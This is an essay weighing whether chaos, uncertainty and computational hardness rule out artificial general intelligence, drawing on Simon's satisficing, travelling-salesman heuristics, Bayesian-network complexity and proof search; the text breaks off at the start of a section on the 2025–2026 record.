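# Does a messy world rule out artificial general intelligence?

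## The argument from a messy world, and the ideas it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do about the same range of tasks as people, about as well as they do. Researchers disagree about whether such a machine is close, distant or already here, and a few hold that nobody can ever build one. Some of those few base their argument on how messy the world is. Running a hospital ward or settling a family quarrel, unlike playing a board game, has no fixed rules or clear winner, and often nobody can work out the best thing to do. They argue that because a computer can only work things out, it will do well at games but never cope with running a ward.

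In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Real environments are ill-structured (nothing fixes the goal, the options or the test of success at the start), chaotic (tiny differences in the starting state grow fast, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict) and uncertain (nobody knows the probabilities).
2. No agent can compute the best action in such an environment.
3. An agent there must therefore rely on heuristics, methods that usually give a good enough answer at low cost, with no guarantee that it is the best one.
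4. Heuristics sometimes fail, and each suits some settings better than others.
5. So no machine can be generally intelligent.

*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) makes a strong version of the argument. It claims that an algorithm exists in a small world where everything is already defined, so it cannot deal with ambiguous or ill-defined problems or create a new way of framing a problem when the old one fails. The paper presents this as a philosophical obstacle that engineering cannot remove. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) makes a milder argument. It observes that AI has succeeded on well-structured problems, and that when people apply AI to an ill-structured problem, somebody usually simplifies it into a well-structured one first. Its objection is that people still do this hard part of the work, which leaves open whether a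 machine could one day do it.

Few people would dispute that much of life is messy, that anyone acting in it relies on heuristics, or that heuristics can fail. The claim that the best action cannot be computed is true in some settings, and in others depends heavily on what "cannot" means. But these premises alone do not show that a messy world rules out artificial general intelligence. The argument must also assume either that general intelligence requires the best action (or a single method that works everywhere), or that people have some way of coping with the mess that machines must lack. Most of the disagreement is about these additional assumptions.

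### What "cannot" can mean

A problem is uncomputable if no program can solve it, however long the program runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses this to argue against a universal problem solver. If the class of tasks is unrestricted, some tasks will encode the halting problem, and no algorithm can guarantee success on all of them, even with unlimited training data. Restricting the class can make success possible, but the machine is then general only relative to that class. The paper concludes that defining AGI as a universal problem solver makes it either impossible or empty. It is right about the impossibility, but "empty" seems too strong, because the tasks people handle form a restricted but enormous class.

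An intractable problem is solvable in principle, but the work grows too fast for large inputs. NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, probably belong here. Chess is finite, so a perfect move exists in every position, but the textbook method for finding it would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes. Yet writing a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human player, is no longer particularly difficult, as Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. These programs haven't solved chess, which shows that a machine can play very well without being able to compute the best move in every position. Chess is about as well-structured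 as a problem gets, though, so the example isn't evidence about messier settings such as hospital wards.

Guaranteeing the best answer often makes a search slow. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (2013) reports that the best shortest-path programs then known took hours to solve the Fifteen Puzzle, a child's sliding-tile toy, and that practitioners therefore rarely used algorithms with this guarantee.

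Finally, "cannot" may mean only that present methods fail. The complaint about people doing the structuring is of this kind. It rests on what AI had managed by early 2025, not on a theorem. Such a record can go out of date in a year or hold for decades, but in either case it cannot support a conclusion about what AI will never do.

Authors easily slide between these meanings, and some obstacles fit none of them. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort the known theorems by mechanism. They put uncomputability under deduction and give intractability its own heading. They also list limits on induction, where too many hypotheses fit a finite body of evidence, and limits on telling things apart, where different causes produce identical observations and no amount of data will separate them. These are shortages of information, which a faster computer does not fix. Much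 of the mess in real life is of this sort. For example, someone selling a house doesn't know what next month's buyer will offer, and more calculation won't supply that information.

The same survey gives an example of an impossibility result with a narrow scope. Under the good regulator theorem, a controller that is both the best possible and as simple as possible must behave as a model of the system it controls. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem applies only to optimal control, and that sufficiently good regulators need not be optimal. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out adequate control of a system too complicated to model. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room comfortable with no model of the weather.

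### What "general" can mean

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two theorists of AI, proposed that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they included every environment that a program could generate. The ideal agent by this measure would perform optimally in all of them. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) also describes the goal of AI in more practical terms, as systems that solve a wide range of problems that people generally think require human-level intelligence. The definition of AGI at the start of this section is of this practical kind. A machine could satisfy it and still perform poorly in nearly all the environments that Legg and Hutter included.

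Under the No Free Lunch theorem, no learning method outperforms any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose a learner has seen the first three answers in a series of yes-or-no questions and must guess the fourth. If every possible series is equally likely, half of those that fit the first three answers continue with a yes, so the learner will be right half the time whatever method it uses. The result depends on treating all problems as equally likely. When some are more likely than others, a method that favours the likely ones can do better, which is why Brcic and Yampolskiy add that free lunches exist where there is more structure.

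Goldfeder and colleagues (including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning) use the theorem to dismiss definitions of AGI that cover anything computable. They also deny that people are general. They argue that evolution shaped humans for a certain set of tasks, and that people can't see how much lies outside it. In their example, Carlsen is good at chess for a human but bad by a computer's standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. On their view, a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

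Both sides have a point, but their dispute matters less to the argument from a messy world than it seems to. If people are specialists, a machine that matched them would be a specialist too, and still as capable as a person. Goldfeder and colleagues do reject as infeasible one definition that measures machines against humans, because they say a system with broad and high performance out of the box would need unlimited resources. They object to most of the other such definitions only because they think "general" is the wrong word. They propose aiming instead for a machine that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, which they would not do if they thought a messy world made human-level machines impossible.

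### Simon's seller

The idea that an agent in a messy world must settle for good enough began as a description of people, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) by Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research. Economists of the time assumed an "economic man" who knows his options and their consequences, ranks every outcome and calculates which option is best. Simon found a complete lack of evidence that anyone does this, or could, in a choice of any complexity. He proposed replacing economic man with an organism that acts sensibly with limited information and limited computing power, an idea he later named bounded rationality.

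His main device is to divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of ranking them finely. In a companion paper of 1956, he used the word "satisfice" for the resulting strategy of searching until an option meets a set standard and then stopping. In the 1955 paper's example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and he has to answer each before he sees the next. He takes the first offer of at least $15,000.

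A rational seller would choose $25,000 over $16,000 if he had both offers at once, but the offers come at different times, so he needs a good acceptance price. Simon derived the best one in an appendix. On any given day, it equals what the seller can expect to get if he refuses that day and sets his later prices optimally.

An invented example shows what the crude rule costs. Suppose one offer comes each day for three days, every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and the seller must take whatever comes on the third day. A seller who knows all this can work backwards. The third day's offer averages $15,000, so he should refuse anything lower on the second day. Half of the second day's offers are higher than that, with an average of $17,500, and refusing the rest leaves him with an average of $15,000, so a seller who reaches the second day can expect $16,250. He should therefore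 accept nothing below $16,250 on the first day, and this plan earns him $16,953 on average. A seller who knows none of this and holds out for $15,000 until the last day averages $16,875, which is $78 less, while one who takes the first offer averages $15,000.

The same rule does badly in a different market. If offers run from $5,000 to $15,000, the seller who sticks to his price refuses everything for two days and averages $10,000, while the best plan would earn $11,953. So the fourth step of the argument, that a heuristic can cost almost nothing in one setting and a lot in another, is correct.

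A seller needs virtually complete information about the offers on every future day to calculate the best price. Simon's answer was that a seller without it can start with a high price, watch what offers come in, and raise or lower his demand accordingly. Simon thought this worked generally. People raise their standards when satisfactory options are easy to find, and they lower their standards or look for options they had not considered when such options are scarce. He also tried looking for a clearly good line, instead of the best one, in two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations, and this method let him cut the number he examined to fewer than 100.

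The 1956 paper considered an animal instead of a seller. In a passage of his autobiography that Collins reproduces in *Simon’s Models of My Life*, Simon recalled that the paper showed how fairly simple choice mechanisms could keep an organism alive in an uncertain environment when it had several needs and no common scale for weighing them. He added that natural selection also satisfices, since survivors only have to be fitter than the competitors that lost.

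An agent that satisfices still faces the difficulty of choosing a model of the world. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon said that decision makers can find the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. Later research supports his view that the setting matters. One family of heuristics predicts an outcome by adding up a few factors with equal weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no simple rule of this kind does well on all the common benchmark data sets, but almost every data set has a simple rule that does well on it. This suggests that an agent could be general without a general method by having many specialised heuristics and picking the right one.

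A critic can fairly ask what chooses among the tools. If it is another heuristic, it too will sometimes fail, and in a strange enough setting none of the tools may fit. I think this is the strongest form of the worry about heuristics.

People and machines might also differ in their ability to make new tools for themselves, since *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* denies that an algorithm could ever do so.

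Simon drew no pessimistic conclusion about machines from this. He suggested at the end of the 1955 paper that studying approximate rationality might guide the design of better computers.

### Do the same premises rule out people?

The argument's premises are about environments and agents, and machines appear only in its conclusion. People are agents in the same environments. Doctors and nurses don't compute the best way to run a hospital ward. They use heuristics, which sometimes fail, and fail more often in unfamiliar situations. If these facts ruled out general intelligence in a machine, they would also rule it out in the staff. But AGI is measured against human ability, so an argument that disqualifies humans contains a mistake. Any impossibility argument can be tested by checking whether its premises also rule out human intelligence.

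A defender can reply that people escape the limit. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* makes this reply, arguing that organisms, from bacteria to humans, define and pursue their own goals and algorithms do not. The reply is coherent, but it changes the argument. Organisms and algorithms face the same messy world, so the argument now depends entirely on the alleged difference between them, which needs its own evidence. Brcic and Yampolskiy assume the opposite, that intelligent behaviour is computable, and they do not prove it either.

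Other differences are a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a teenager learning to drive does not have to hit a utility pole thousands of times to learn to steer around it, whereas a machine learning system has to acquire that common sense from scratch. If so, people have better heuristics for driving than machines built with present methods.

The test has limits. An argument can fail it and still have a true conclusion, since engineers may never find heuristics as good as human ones. Some arguments are about only one way of building a machine, such as learning from a finite set of examples. The existence of people does not directly refute such claims, because people acquired many of their abilities through evolution.

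Nine cases put the inference to work:

- Planning a shortest route and diagnosing a fault are problems with exact answers that may take too long to find.
- Mathematical proofs and puzzles offer a check on whether proven difficulty predicts what AI systems can do.
- AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent for every computable environment.
- Weather forecasting shows what chaos puts out of reach, and for how long ahead.
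- Dividing savings among investments and forecasting world events both require decisions without known probabilities.
- Designing a house and finding new uses for a screwdriver are problems that start without a fixed list of options.
- The Ingenia theorem is a claimed proof that nobody can feasibly produce human-like AI by learning from data.
- Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith claim that nobody can model complex systems, such as the human mind, well enough to build AGI.
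- AI agents and driverless cars already work on untidy tasks, and their record is evidence of a more direct kind.

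## Shortest routes and fault diagnosis: exact and approximate solutions

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman has to visit every city on a list once and return home by the shortest route. The problem is very well-structured, since the goal, the options and the test of success never change. It is difficult because there are so many possible routes. From a given starting city, the other n − 1 cities can be visited in (n − 1)! orders, but only half of these need checking, because reversing a tour doesn't change its length. Ten cities therefore allow 181,440 tours, and 20 cities allow about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would need less than a thousandth of a second for ten cities, almost two years for 20, and nearly ten million years for 25.

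Checking every tour is slow, but that doesn't show that the problem itself is hard, because a faster method might exist. The evidence that it is hard comes from comparing it with other problems. Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n<sup>3</sup>. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which the evidence for a "yes" can be checked fast. One such problem is whether a tour shorter than 1,000 kilometres exists, because checking a proposed tour only requires adding up its legs. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem and thousands of others are NP-hard. Nobody has found a fast method for any of them, and most researchers believe that none exists, but this belief, written P ≠ NP, remains unproven.

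If it is correct, no method is both fast and exact on every input. Johnson and McGeoch (1997), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, describe the two options this leaves. One is to use heuristics that quickly find a tour close to the shortest. The other is to look for exact methods that are fast on the inputs people have, even if they are too slow to use on the worst ones.

### A tour of four towns

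An invented example shows how two of the simplest heuristics work. Four towns lie at the points of a compass. North and South are 10 km apart, West and East are 24 km apart, and every other pair is 13 km apart.

A salesman using the nearest-neighbour heuristic always goes to the closest town he has not yet visited. Starting in West, he finds North and South equally close and picks North. South is now closer than East, so he goes there next, and then to East. He is then 24 km from West, and returning there brings his tour to 60 km.

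A second heuristic, 2-Opt, improves an existing tour. It removes two legs, reconnects the two loose pieces in the other possible way, and keeps the change if the tour gets shorter. Here the salesman can replace North–South and East–West, which total 34 km, with North–East and South–West, which total 26 km. The new tour is 52 km long. Four towns allow only three tours, and the third is also 60 km, so 52 km is the shortest possible. With thousands of cities, a tour can be longer than necessary even when no such swap would shorten it.

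### What a fast method can guarantee

How close to the shortest tour can a fast method promise to come? The answer depends on what the distances are like.

If distances can be arbitrary, no fast method can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest, unless P = NP. Sahni and Gonzalez proved this in 1976. Their proof uses a map on which roads join only some pairs of towns, and gives every road a length of 1 and every missing road an enormous length. If a round trip can visit every town once using only roads, the shortest tour is short; otherwise, every tour includes an enormous leg. A method that always came within 100 times the shortest tour could therefore solve the NP-hard problem of determining whether such a round trip exists.

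Real distances usually obey the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from one city to another is never longer than going through a third. This makes a large difference. Nicos Christofides found a fast method in 1976 that never produces a tour more than 3/2 times as long as the shortest, and Johnson and McGeoch explain why it works:

1. Find the shortest set of legs that connects all the cities. It cannot be longer than the shortest tour, because removing one leg from a tour leaves the cities connected. In the example, the legs from North to each of the other towns do this, and they total 36 km.
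2. Some cities now have an odd number of legs. Join these cities in pairs, using the shortest extra legs possible. The extra legs never exceed half the shortest tour. In the example all four towns have an odd number, and the pairs North–West and South–East add 26 km.
3. Every city now has an even number of legs, so the salesman can travel along each leg exactly once and end up at home. West, North, South, East, North, West is such a trip, and it is 62 km long.
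4. Skip any repeated visit. By the triangle inequality, this cannot make the trip longer.

The total in the third step is at most 1.5 times the length of the shortest tour. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) also derives a cruder version, which travels every leg from the first step twice and guarantees a tour at most twice as long as the shortest. In the last step, the salesman can choose which visit to North to skip. Skipping the second gives the 60 km tour again, but skipping the first gives the 52 km one. Johnson and McGeoch report that choosing the shortcuts carefully improved tours of random points by about 5%.

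Christofides' factor of 3/2 was the best known for four decades, until *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (2020) lowered it by a tiny amount. The same paper cites a proof that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a factor below 123/122, which is less than 1% above the shortest route. Nobody knows where the true limit lies between 123/122 and just under 3/2.

For points in a plane with straight-line distances, even that limit disappears. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell found methods that let the user choose any permitted error above zero and still run in polynomial time, though the work rises steeply as the error shrinks. *A Gap-ETH-Tight Approximation Scheme for Euclidean TSP* (Kisfaludi-Bak, Nederlof and Węgrzycki, 2025) gives a method whose running time contains a factor that grows exponentially with one divided by the error, so halving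 the error squares that factor. The paper also shows that, under a plausible assumption, no method can do better.

### What happens in practice

Guarantees describe the worst case, and Johnson and McGeoch compare them with measured results. The shortest tour is unknown for most large inputs, so they compared the length of each tour with a calculated lower bound on the shortest length. On their geometric inputs, this bound is usually less than 1% below the length of the shortest tour. The figures are for 10,000 cities.

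| Method | Worst case if the triangle inequality holds | Average on random points in a plane | Average on random distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | At most 7.5 times the shortest | 24% above the bound | 360% above the bound |
| Christofides | 1.5 times the shortest | 10% above | Not tested |
| 2-Opt | 25 times the shortest or more, from a bad starting tour | 5% above | 125% above |

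On random points in a plane, all three do far better than their worst cases, and 2-Opt gave the best results despite having the weakest guarantee. Results were similar on inputs from circuit boards and real cities. A more elaborate swapping method, due to Lin and Kernighan, typically came within 1–2% of the shortest route.

For the last column, the experimenters drew the distance between each pair of cities independently at random, so two cities could both be close to a third and far from each other. The same heuristics did much worse, and their errors grew with the number of cities. Johnson and McGeoch note that these inputs have no apparent practical use. The results do show, however, that the heuristics work well because ordinary geography has a helpful structure.

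Exact methods have also solved much larger problems than the number of possible tours would suggest. The largest problem solved exactly grew from 49 cities in 1954 to 2,392 in 1987 and 85,900 in 2006, according to a list of records from the University of Waterloo. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) report in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* that the 85,900-city problem took over 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

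The method behind these records finds the shortest tour without listing every tour. It first solves a looser problem in which the salesman can use a fraction of a road, such as half. The amounts used of the roads at each city must still add up to two, one for arriving and one for leaving. This problem is much easier, and because it still permits every real tour, the length of its solution is a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour. The program then adds rules that every real tour obeys but the current solution breaks. Each rule raises the bound or leaves it the same. When the rules stop helping, the program picks a road and considers separately the tours that use it and those that don't. Once the bound across all cases reaches the length of a known tour, that tour must be the shortest.

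In 2025 William Cook and three colleagues used this method to find the shortest walk around 81,998 bars in South Korea. There are roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros possible tours. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* contrasts this result with a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities, which is true only if the laptop checks every tour.

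Most of the work went into proving that the tour was the shortest. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun's heuristic program found a tour less than 0.1% longer than the shortest within an hour of his receiving the data. By the next day he had the shortest tour, but proving that it was the shortest took about two more months. The whole project used about 44 years of processor time. Someone who only wanted to visit the bars could have used Helsgaun's tour without waiting for the proof.

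For still larger problems, researchers have found good tours and bounded their error, but have not proved that the tours are the shortest. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* lists a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible tour. Waterloo's *1,331,906,450 Stars* lists a tour of that many stars that is at most 0.38% too long, and Cook's team thinks most of this gap comes from a weak lower bound on the shortest length rather than a poor tour.

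So for routes, the claim that no agent can compute the best action is often false, and where it is true, an agent can still find a route almost as short as the best one. We can't safely assume the same of other problems. Johnson and McGeoch warn that the travelling salesman problem is probably untypical, because most problems of its kind seem much harder to solve exactly and simple heuristics do worse on many of them. The Korean team also could not rule out that it had been lucky with its data, since its computation takes too long to repeat many times.

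### From symptoms to causes

A mechanic diagnosing a car that won't start has to reason from what she can see to what caused it. A Bayesian network is a standard way to describe such problems. It has a node for each uncertain fact, and arrows that run from causes to effects and never lead back to the same node. Each node has a table of how probable its values are, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of any complete set of values.

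Suppose that 2% of cars have a dead battery and, independently, 1% have an empty tank. Either fault stops the car from starting, and 1% of cars with neither fault won't start anyway. The headlights are dim in 90% of cars with a dead battery and in 5% of the others. A car comes in that won't start and has dim lights. The probability of these symptoms occurring together with a dead battery and some fuel in the tank is 0.02 × 0.99 × 1 × 0.9, or about 0.0178. The probabilities for the other three combinations of faults add up to less than 0.0012, so about 94% of cars with these symptoms have a dead battery and some fuel in the tank.

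Fault diagnosis seems to pose the same difficulty as the travelling salesman problem, because the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of possible faults. Two faults make four combinations, 30 make about a billion, and 100 make more than 10<sup>30</sup>. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating probabilities exactly in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating them is also NP-hard.

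The reason is that a network can encode a logical puzzle. Suppose it has 50 statements, each made true or false by a fair coin toss, and a final node that is true only if the statements satisfy all the puzzle's conditions. The probability that the final node is true is zero if the puzzle has no solution and at least 1 in 2<sup>50</sup> if it has any. A method that always came within a factor of 100 of the right answer would have to return zero in the first case and a positive number in the second. It would therefore determine whether the puzzle has a solution, which is NP-hard for puzzles in general.

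A mechanic may not need an estimate within a given factor of the true probability, and may accept an error of a few percentage points instead. Simulation can often achieve this when she reasons forwards. To estimate how many cars won't start, she can have a computer generate thousands of cars according to the tables and count the ones that don't. To reason backwards, she can count only the generated cars that show the symptoms in front of her, but if just one in a billion does, nearly all the simulation is wasted. The hardness result covers this case too, since Dagum and Luby (1997) state in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that approximation in any sense is NP-hard once there is even a single observation. They add that this holds for networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, so it does not settle the question for networks without such extremes.

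An agent could also do without the probabilities and just draw examples of likely causes. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, an explanation of these results by the machine-learning group Princeton LIPS, points out that drawing examples is sometimes fast even when calculating their probabilities is not. This helps with some networks but not all.

### Why approximation is not enough

Many cognitive scientists describe perception, language and other mental abilities as Bayesian reasoning. Critics object that the calculations would be intractable for a brain, and a common answer is that the brain only approximates them. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue that this answer is insufficient.

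Their example is the search for the most probable explanation, the combination of causes with the highest probability given the observations. Finding it is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest. For any fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1, such as 10%, finding an explanation at least that probable is also NP-hard.

The last result shows that satisficing, or settling for a good-enough answer, does not by itself make a problem easy. Simon's house seller could tell immediately whether an offer met his price, and offers kept arriving. But in a large network, an explanation that meets the standard may exist but be extremely hard to find, however modest the standard is.

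Yet people who write programs for Bayesian networks often find that their approximations run quickly and do well. According to Kwisthout and colleagues, this happens because the theorems cover every possible network, while programmers try their methods on only some networks, and the methods do well on those for which the problem was already tractable. These cases are easy because their inputs are restricted. Anyone who claims that a mind or a machine can do the calculation should therefore say which restriction applies. Kwisthout and colleagues do not deny that brains approximate.

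The restriction they describe is bounded treewidth. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree, in which there is only one path between any two nodes. Suppose 100 yes-or-no nodes form a chain, the simplest kind of tree, and each depends only on the one before. To find the most probable combination, someone can work along the chain and keep only the most probable way of reaching "yes" and of reaching "no" at each node, because earlier nodes affect later ones only through that node. This gives the exact answer with a few hundred multiplications, without comparing all 2<sup>100</sup> combinations.

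This doesn't work when the network has loops, because two nodes can then influence each other by more than one path. The program has to keep track of nodes in groups, and treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group it needs. With a treewidth of 3, the program needs at most 100 tables of 16 entries for the same 100 nodes, but with a treewidth of 30, a single table may have over two billion entries. The work grows exponentially with the treewidth but only in proportion to the number of nodes, so a big network is easy if it is sparse enough. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, adds that the number of values each node can take must also stay small.

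Another way to handle loops is to choose a few nodes that together break every loop, try each combination of values for those nodes, and treat what remains as a tree. With ten yes-or-no nodes, this takes 1,024 easy calculations. Suermondt and Cooper, in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, proved that choosing the best set of nodes is itself NP-hard. They used a fast heuristic to find a small set instead.

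Solomon Shimony showed in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) that the most probable explanation remains hard to find under various limits on a network's shape. Networks used in real diagnosis may not have low treewidth either. In this kind of calculation, all the possible causes of a symptom end up in one group, so a symptom with 30 possible causes gives a treewidth of at least 30. A program then needs some other regularity, such as causes that act independently of one another. Researchers know less about what makes approximation easy than about what makes exact calculation easy. Kwisthout (2015) says it is unclear whether approximation is ever tractable under different conditions from exact calculation.

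### Testing Branwen's replies

Gwern Branwen's well-known essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues against the claim that AI will never do much better than people because the important tasks are NP-hard or worse. On that view, even the best agent could solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and would gain only slightly from doing so. Branwen's version of the claim lists both the travelling salesman problem and Bayesian networks among the hard tasks. He offers seven ways around the difficulty and several replies about speed and consequences, and says that any one of his main objections would destroy the argument. The travelling salesman problem and Bayesian networks show that some of his replies are better than others.

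Branwen's reply about approximation works for routes. He cites the tour of the world's cities, and on any ordinary map an approximate route adds only a trivial distance. The reply does not work for diagnosis, where finding an approximate solution is also NP-hard. Branwen also recommends randomised methods. Random starting points help find tours, but Kwisthout reports that approximating Bayesian inference by sampling is intractable in general. Most of Branwen's evidence comes from routes and logical puzzles, and a reader who knew only those examples would expect approximation to work more widely than it does.

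Two other replies work for both problems. The first is to give up generality and use a method suited to the particular inputs. Such a method can exploit straight-line distances for the salesman and low treewidth for the mechanic. Kwisthout and colleagues also recommend this, although they wrote to warn against complacency, whereas Branwen wrote to dismiss pessimism. The second reply is to change the problem. A mechanic with a confusing set of symptoms can measure the battery's voltage instead of thinking harder, and then she no longer needs to consider both possibilities for the battery. A delivery firm can move a depot or let a parcel wait until tomorrow. Agents in the real world can make such changes all the time, but the theorems take the input as given, so they don't cover them.

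Branwen replies that typical inputs are easier than the worst ones. This is true of routes on real maps, where people have measured it for decades. For fault diagnosis, it depends on the network, and success on one network is little evidence of success on a denser one.

Without a better method than exhaustive search, a much faster computer can handle only slightly larger problems. A computer a million times faster could search through the combinations of about 20 more yes-or-no causes, or check every tour of 24 cities in the time the slower one needed for 20. No machine that checked tours one by one could have found the shortest route around the Korean bars. Branwen also mentions that P might equal NP. That is possible, but few researchers expect it, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

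None of these limits applies only to machines. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that P ≠ NP would plausibly restrict brains as much as computers, and that machines would only need better imperfect heuristics than ours to surpass us. A mechanic faces the same network as a diagnostic program. If she copes, either the cases she meets have a helpful structure or she makes mistakes on the ones that don't, and the same could be true of a machine.

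In a LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI*, one commenter thought that Branwen had gone too far the other way. The commenter argued that complexity is still a decent guide to what is hard, especially if one asks how difficult it is to approximate an answer in an average case rather than find the exact answer in the worst case. By that standard, finding a short route is easy. Diagnosis is harder to classify, because its difficulty depends on which networks occur in practice, and the proofs of Cooper, Dagum and Luby don't cover that. To use these proofs as an argument against AGI, someone would have to show that the diagnoses people manage to make every day involve the hard networks, and then explain how people make them.

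## Proofs and puzzles: does proven difficulty predict what AI can do?

Mathematics has none of the mess of a hospital ward. Once mathematicians agree on their axioms (the assumptions they start from) and on the rules for drawing conclusions, a computer can mechanically check a fully written-out proof. But logicians and computer scientists have shown that finding a proof is extremely hard in general, so mathematics is a good place to test whether proven difficulty predicts what AI can do.

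### The argument from combinatorial explosion

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. Progress was much slower. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill blamed what he called the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to group the items in a program's store of knowledge grows so fast with the size of the store that it soon cancels out any gain from a faster computer.

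Michael Rabin, a computer scientist, made the argument more precise in 1974. His main example was Presburger arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and addition but not multiplication. One statement in it is that every whole number is either some number added to itself or one more than such a sum. A method exists that correctly decides whether any statement in Presburger arithmetic is true. But Rabin and Michael Fischer proved that, for any such method and any large enough n, some statement of n symbols takes more than 2<sup>2<sup>cn</sup></sup> steps, where c is a fixed positive number. If c were 0.1 and the bound applied at 100 symbols, some statement of that length would take more than 2<sup>1,024</sup> steps, a number with 309 digits.

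The philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, give an updated version:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics. The theory of computation accurately measures how difficult it is, by treating it as a single problem: given any statement, determine whether it follows from the axioms.
2. For a wide range of the axioms mathematicians use, this problem has high complexity.
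3. If a problem has high complexity, deciding arbitrary instances of it is inherently difficult for any computer that people can build and use.
4. So AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of one of the central goals of mathematics.

The second premise rests on theorems. If the axioms are consistent and cover ordinary arithmetic, including multiplication, no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. A program can list all possible proofs and check each one, so it will eventually find a proof if there is one. If there is none, it may run forever. For some weaker systems, such as Presburger arithmetic, a program can always give an answer, but it is often very slow. Even in the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", no fast method can recognise every statement that is true in all cases, unless P = NP.

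Dean and Naibo also consider whether neural networks could get around this difficulty by doing many calculations at once. They answer that any real chip has a fixed number of processors, which cannot keep up with a problem whose work grows without limit.

They believe that finding proofs is hard for computers for essentially the same reason that it is hard for people. Even if their argument is right, a machine could still be as good at mathematics as a person, so it is no objection to AGI. They predict that AI will not make mathematics much easier, and we can check this against events.

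### From arbitrary statements to interesting ones

The third premise is about arbitrary statements, but mathematicians work on particular ones. Theorems about worst-case difficulty apply to infinite families of questions, not to single questions. A very short program prints the correct answer to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. That program prints either "true" or "false", but nobody knows which. Some program likewise prints the correct answers to any finite list of questions. So no theorem of this kind could show that the Riemann hypothesis is hard to settle.

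The first premise extends the argument from arbitrary statements to interesting ones by assuming that the difficulty of the whole family is a good measure of the difficulty mathematicians face. Dean and Naibo recognise that the questions that interest mathematicians might be easier or harder than the average statement. They compare this to testing whether a number is prime, where a special method has long made the test easier for numbers of the form 2<sup>m</sup> − 1. Rabin pointed out in 1974 that this possible difference in difficulty matters, but Dean and Naibo know of no systematic attempt to study it.

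They therefore examine three open questions that computers had helped to answer:

- **The Robbins problem** asks whether three short axioms are enough to define a Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1990s William McCune's program EQP found a 13-line derivation that settled it, after a run of eight days.
- **The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem** asks whether someone who colours the whole numbers from 1 to n red or blue must eventually give three numbers with a<sup>2</sup> + b<sup>2</sup> = c<sup>2</sup> the same colour. A program showed in 2016 that this can be avoided up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Its proof takes up over 200 terabytes.
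- **The cap set problem** asks how many points a certain kind of grid can hold without three of them lying in a line. FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to write and improve short programs, found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. It took about 2.5 million rounds.

According to Dean and Naibo, all three are cases of brute-force search, in which a program generates candidates and tests them. They add that a search could settle each question by finding one finite object, such as a large enough set of points. Many famous conjectures can't be proved this way. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One counterexample would refute it, but no number of successful examples would prove it.

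From this they predicted that AI's influence on mathematics would be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". They knew of no high-profile open question that a computer could reasonably be said to have resolved, and thought the first might be a long way off, if it ever came. One of their examples was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions.

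### The record in 2025 and 2026

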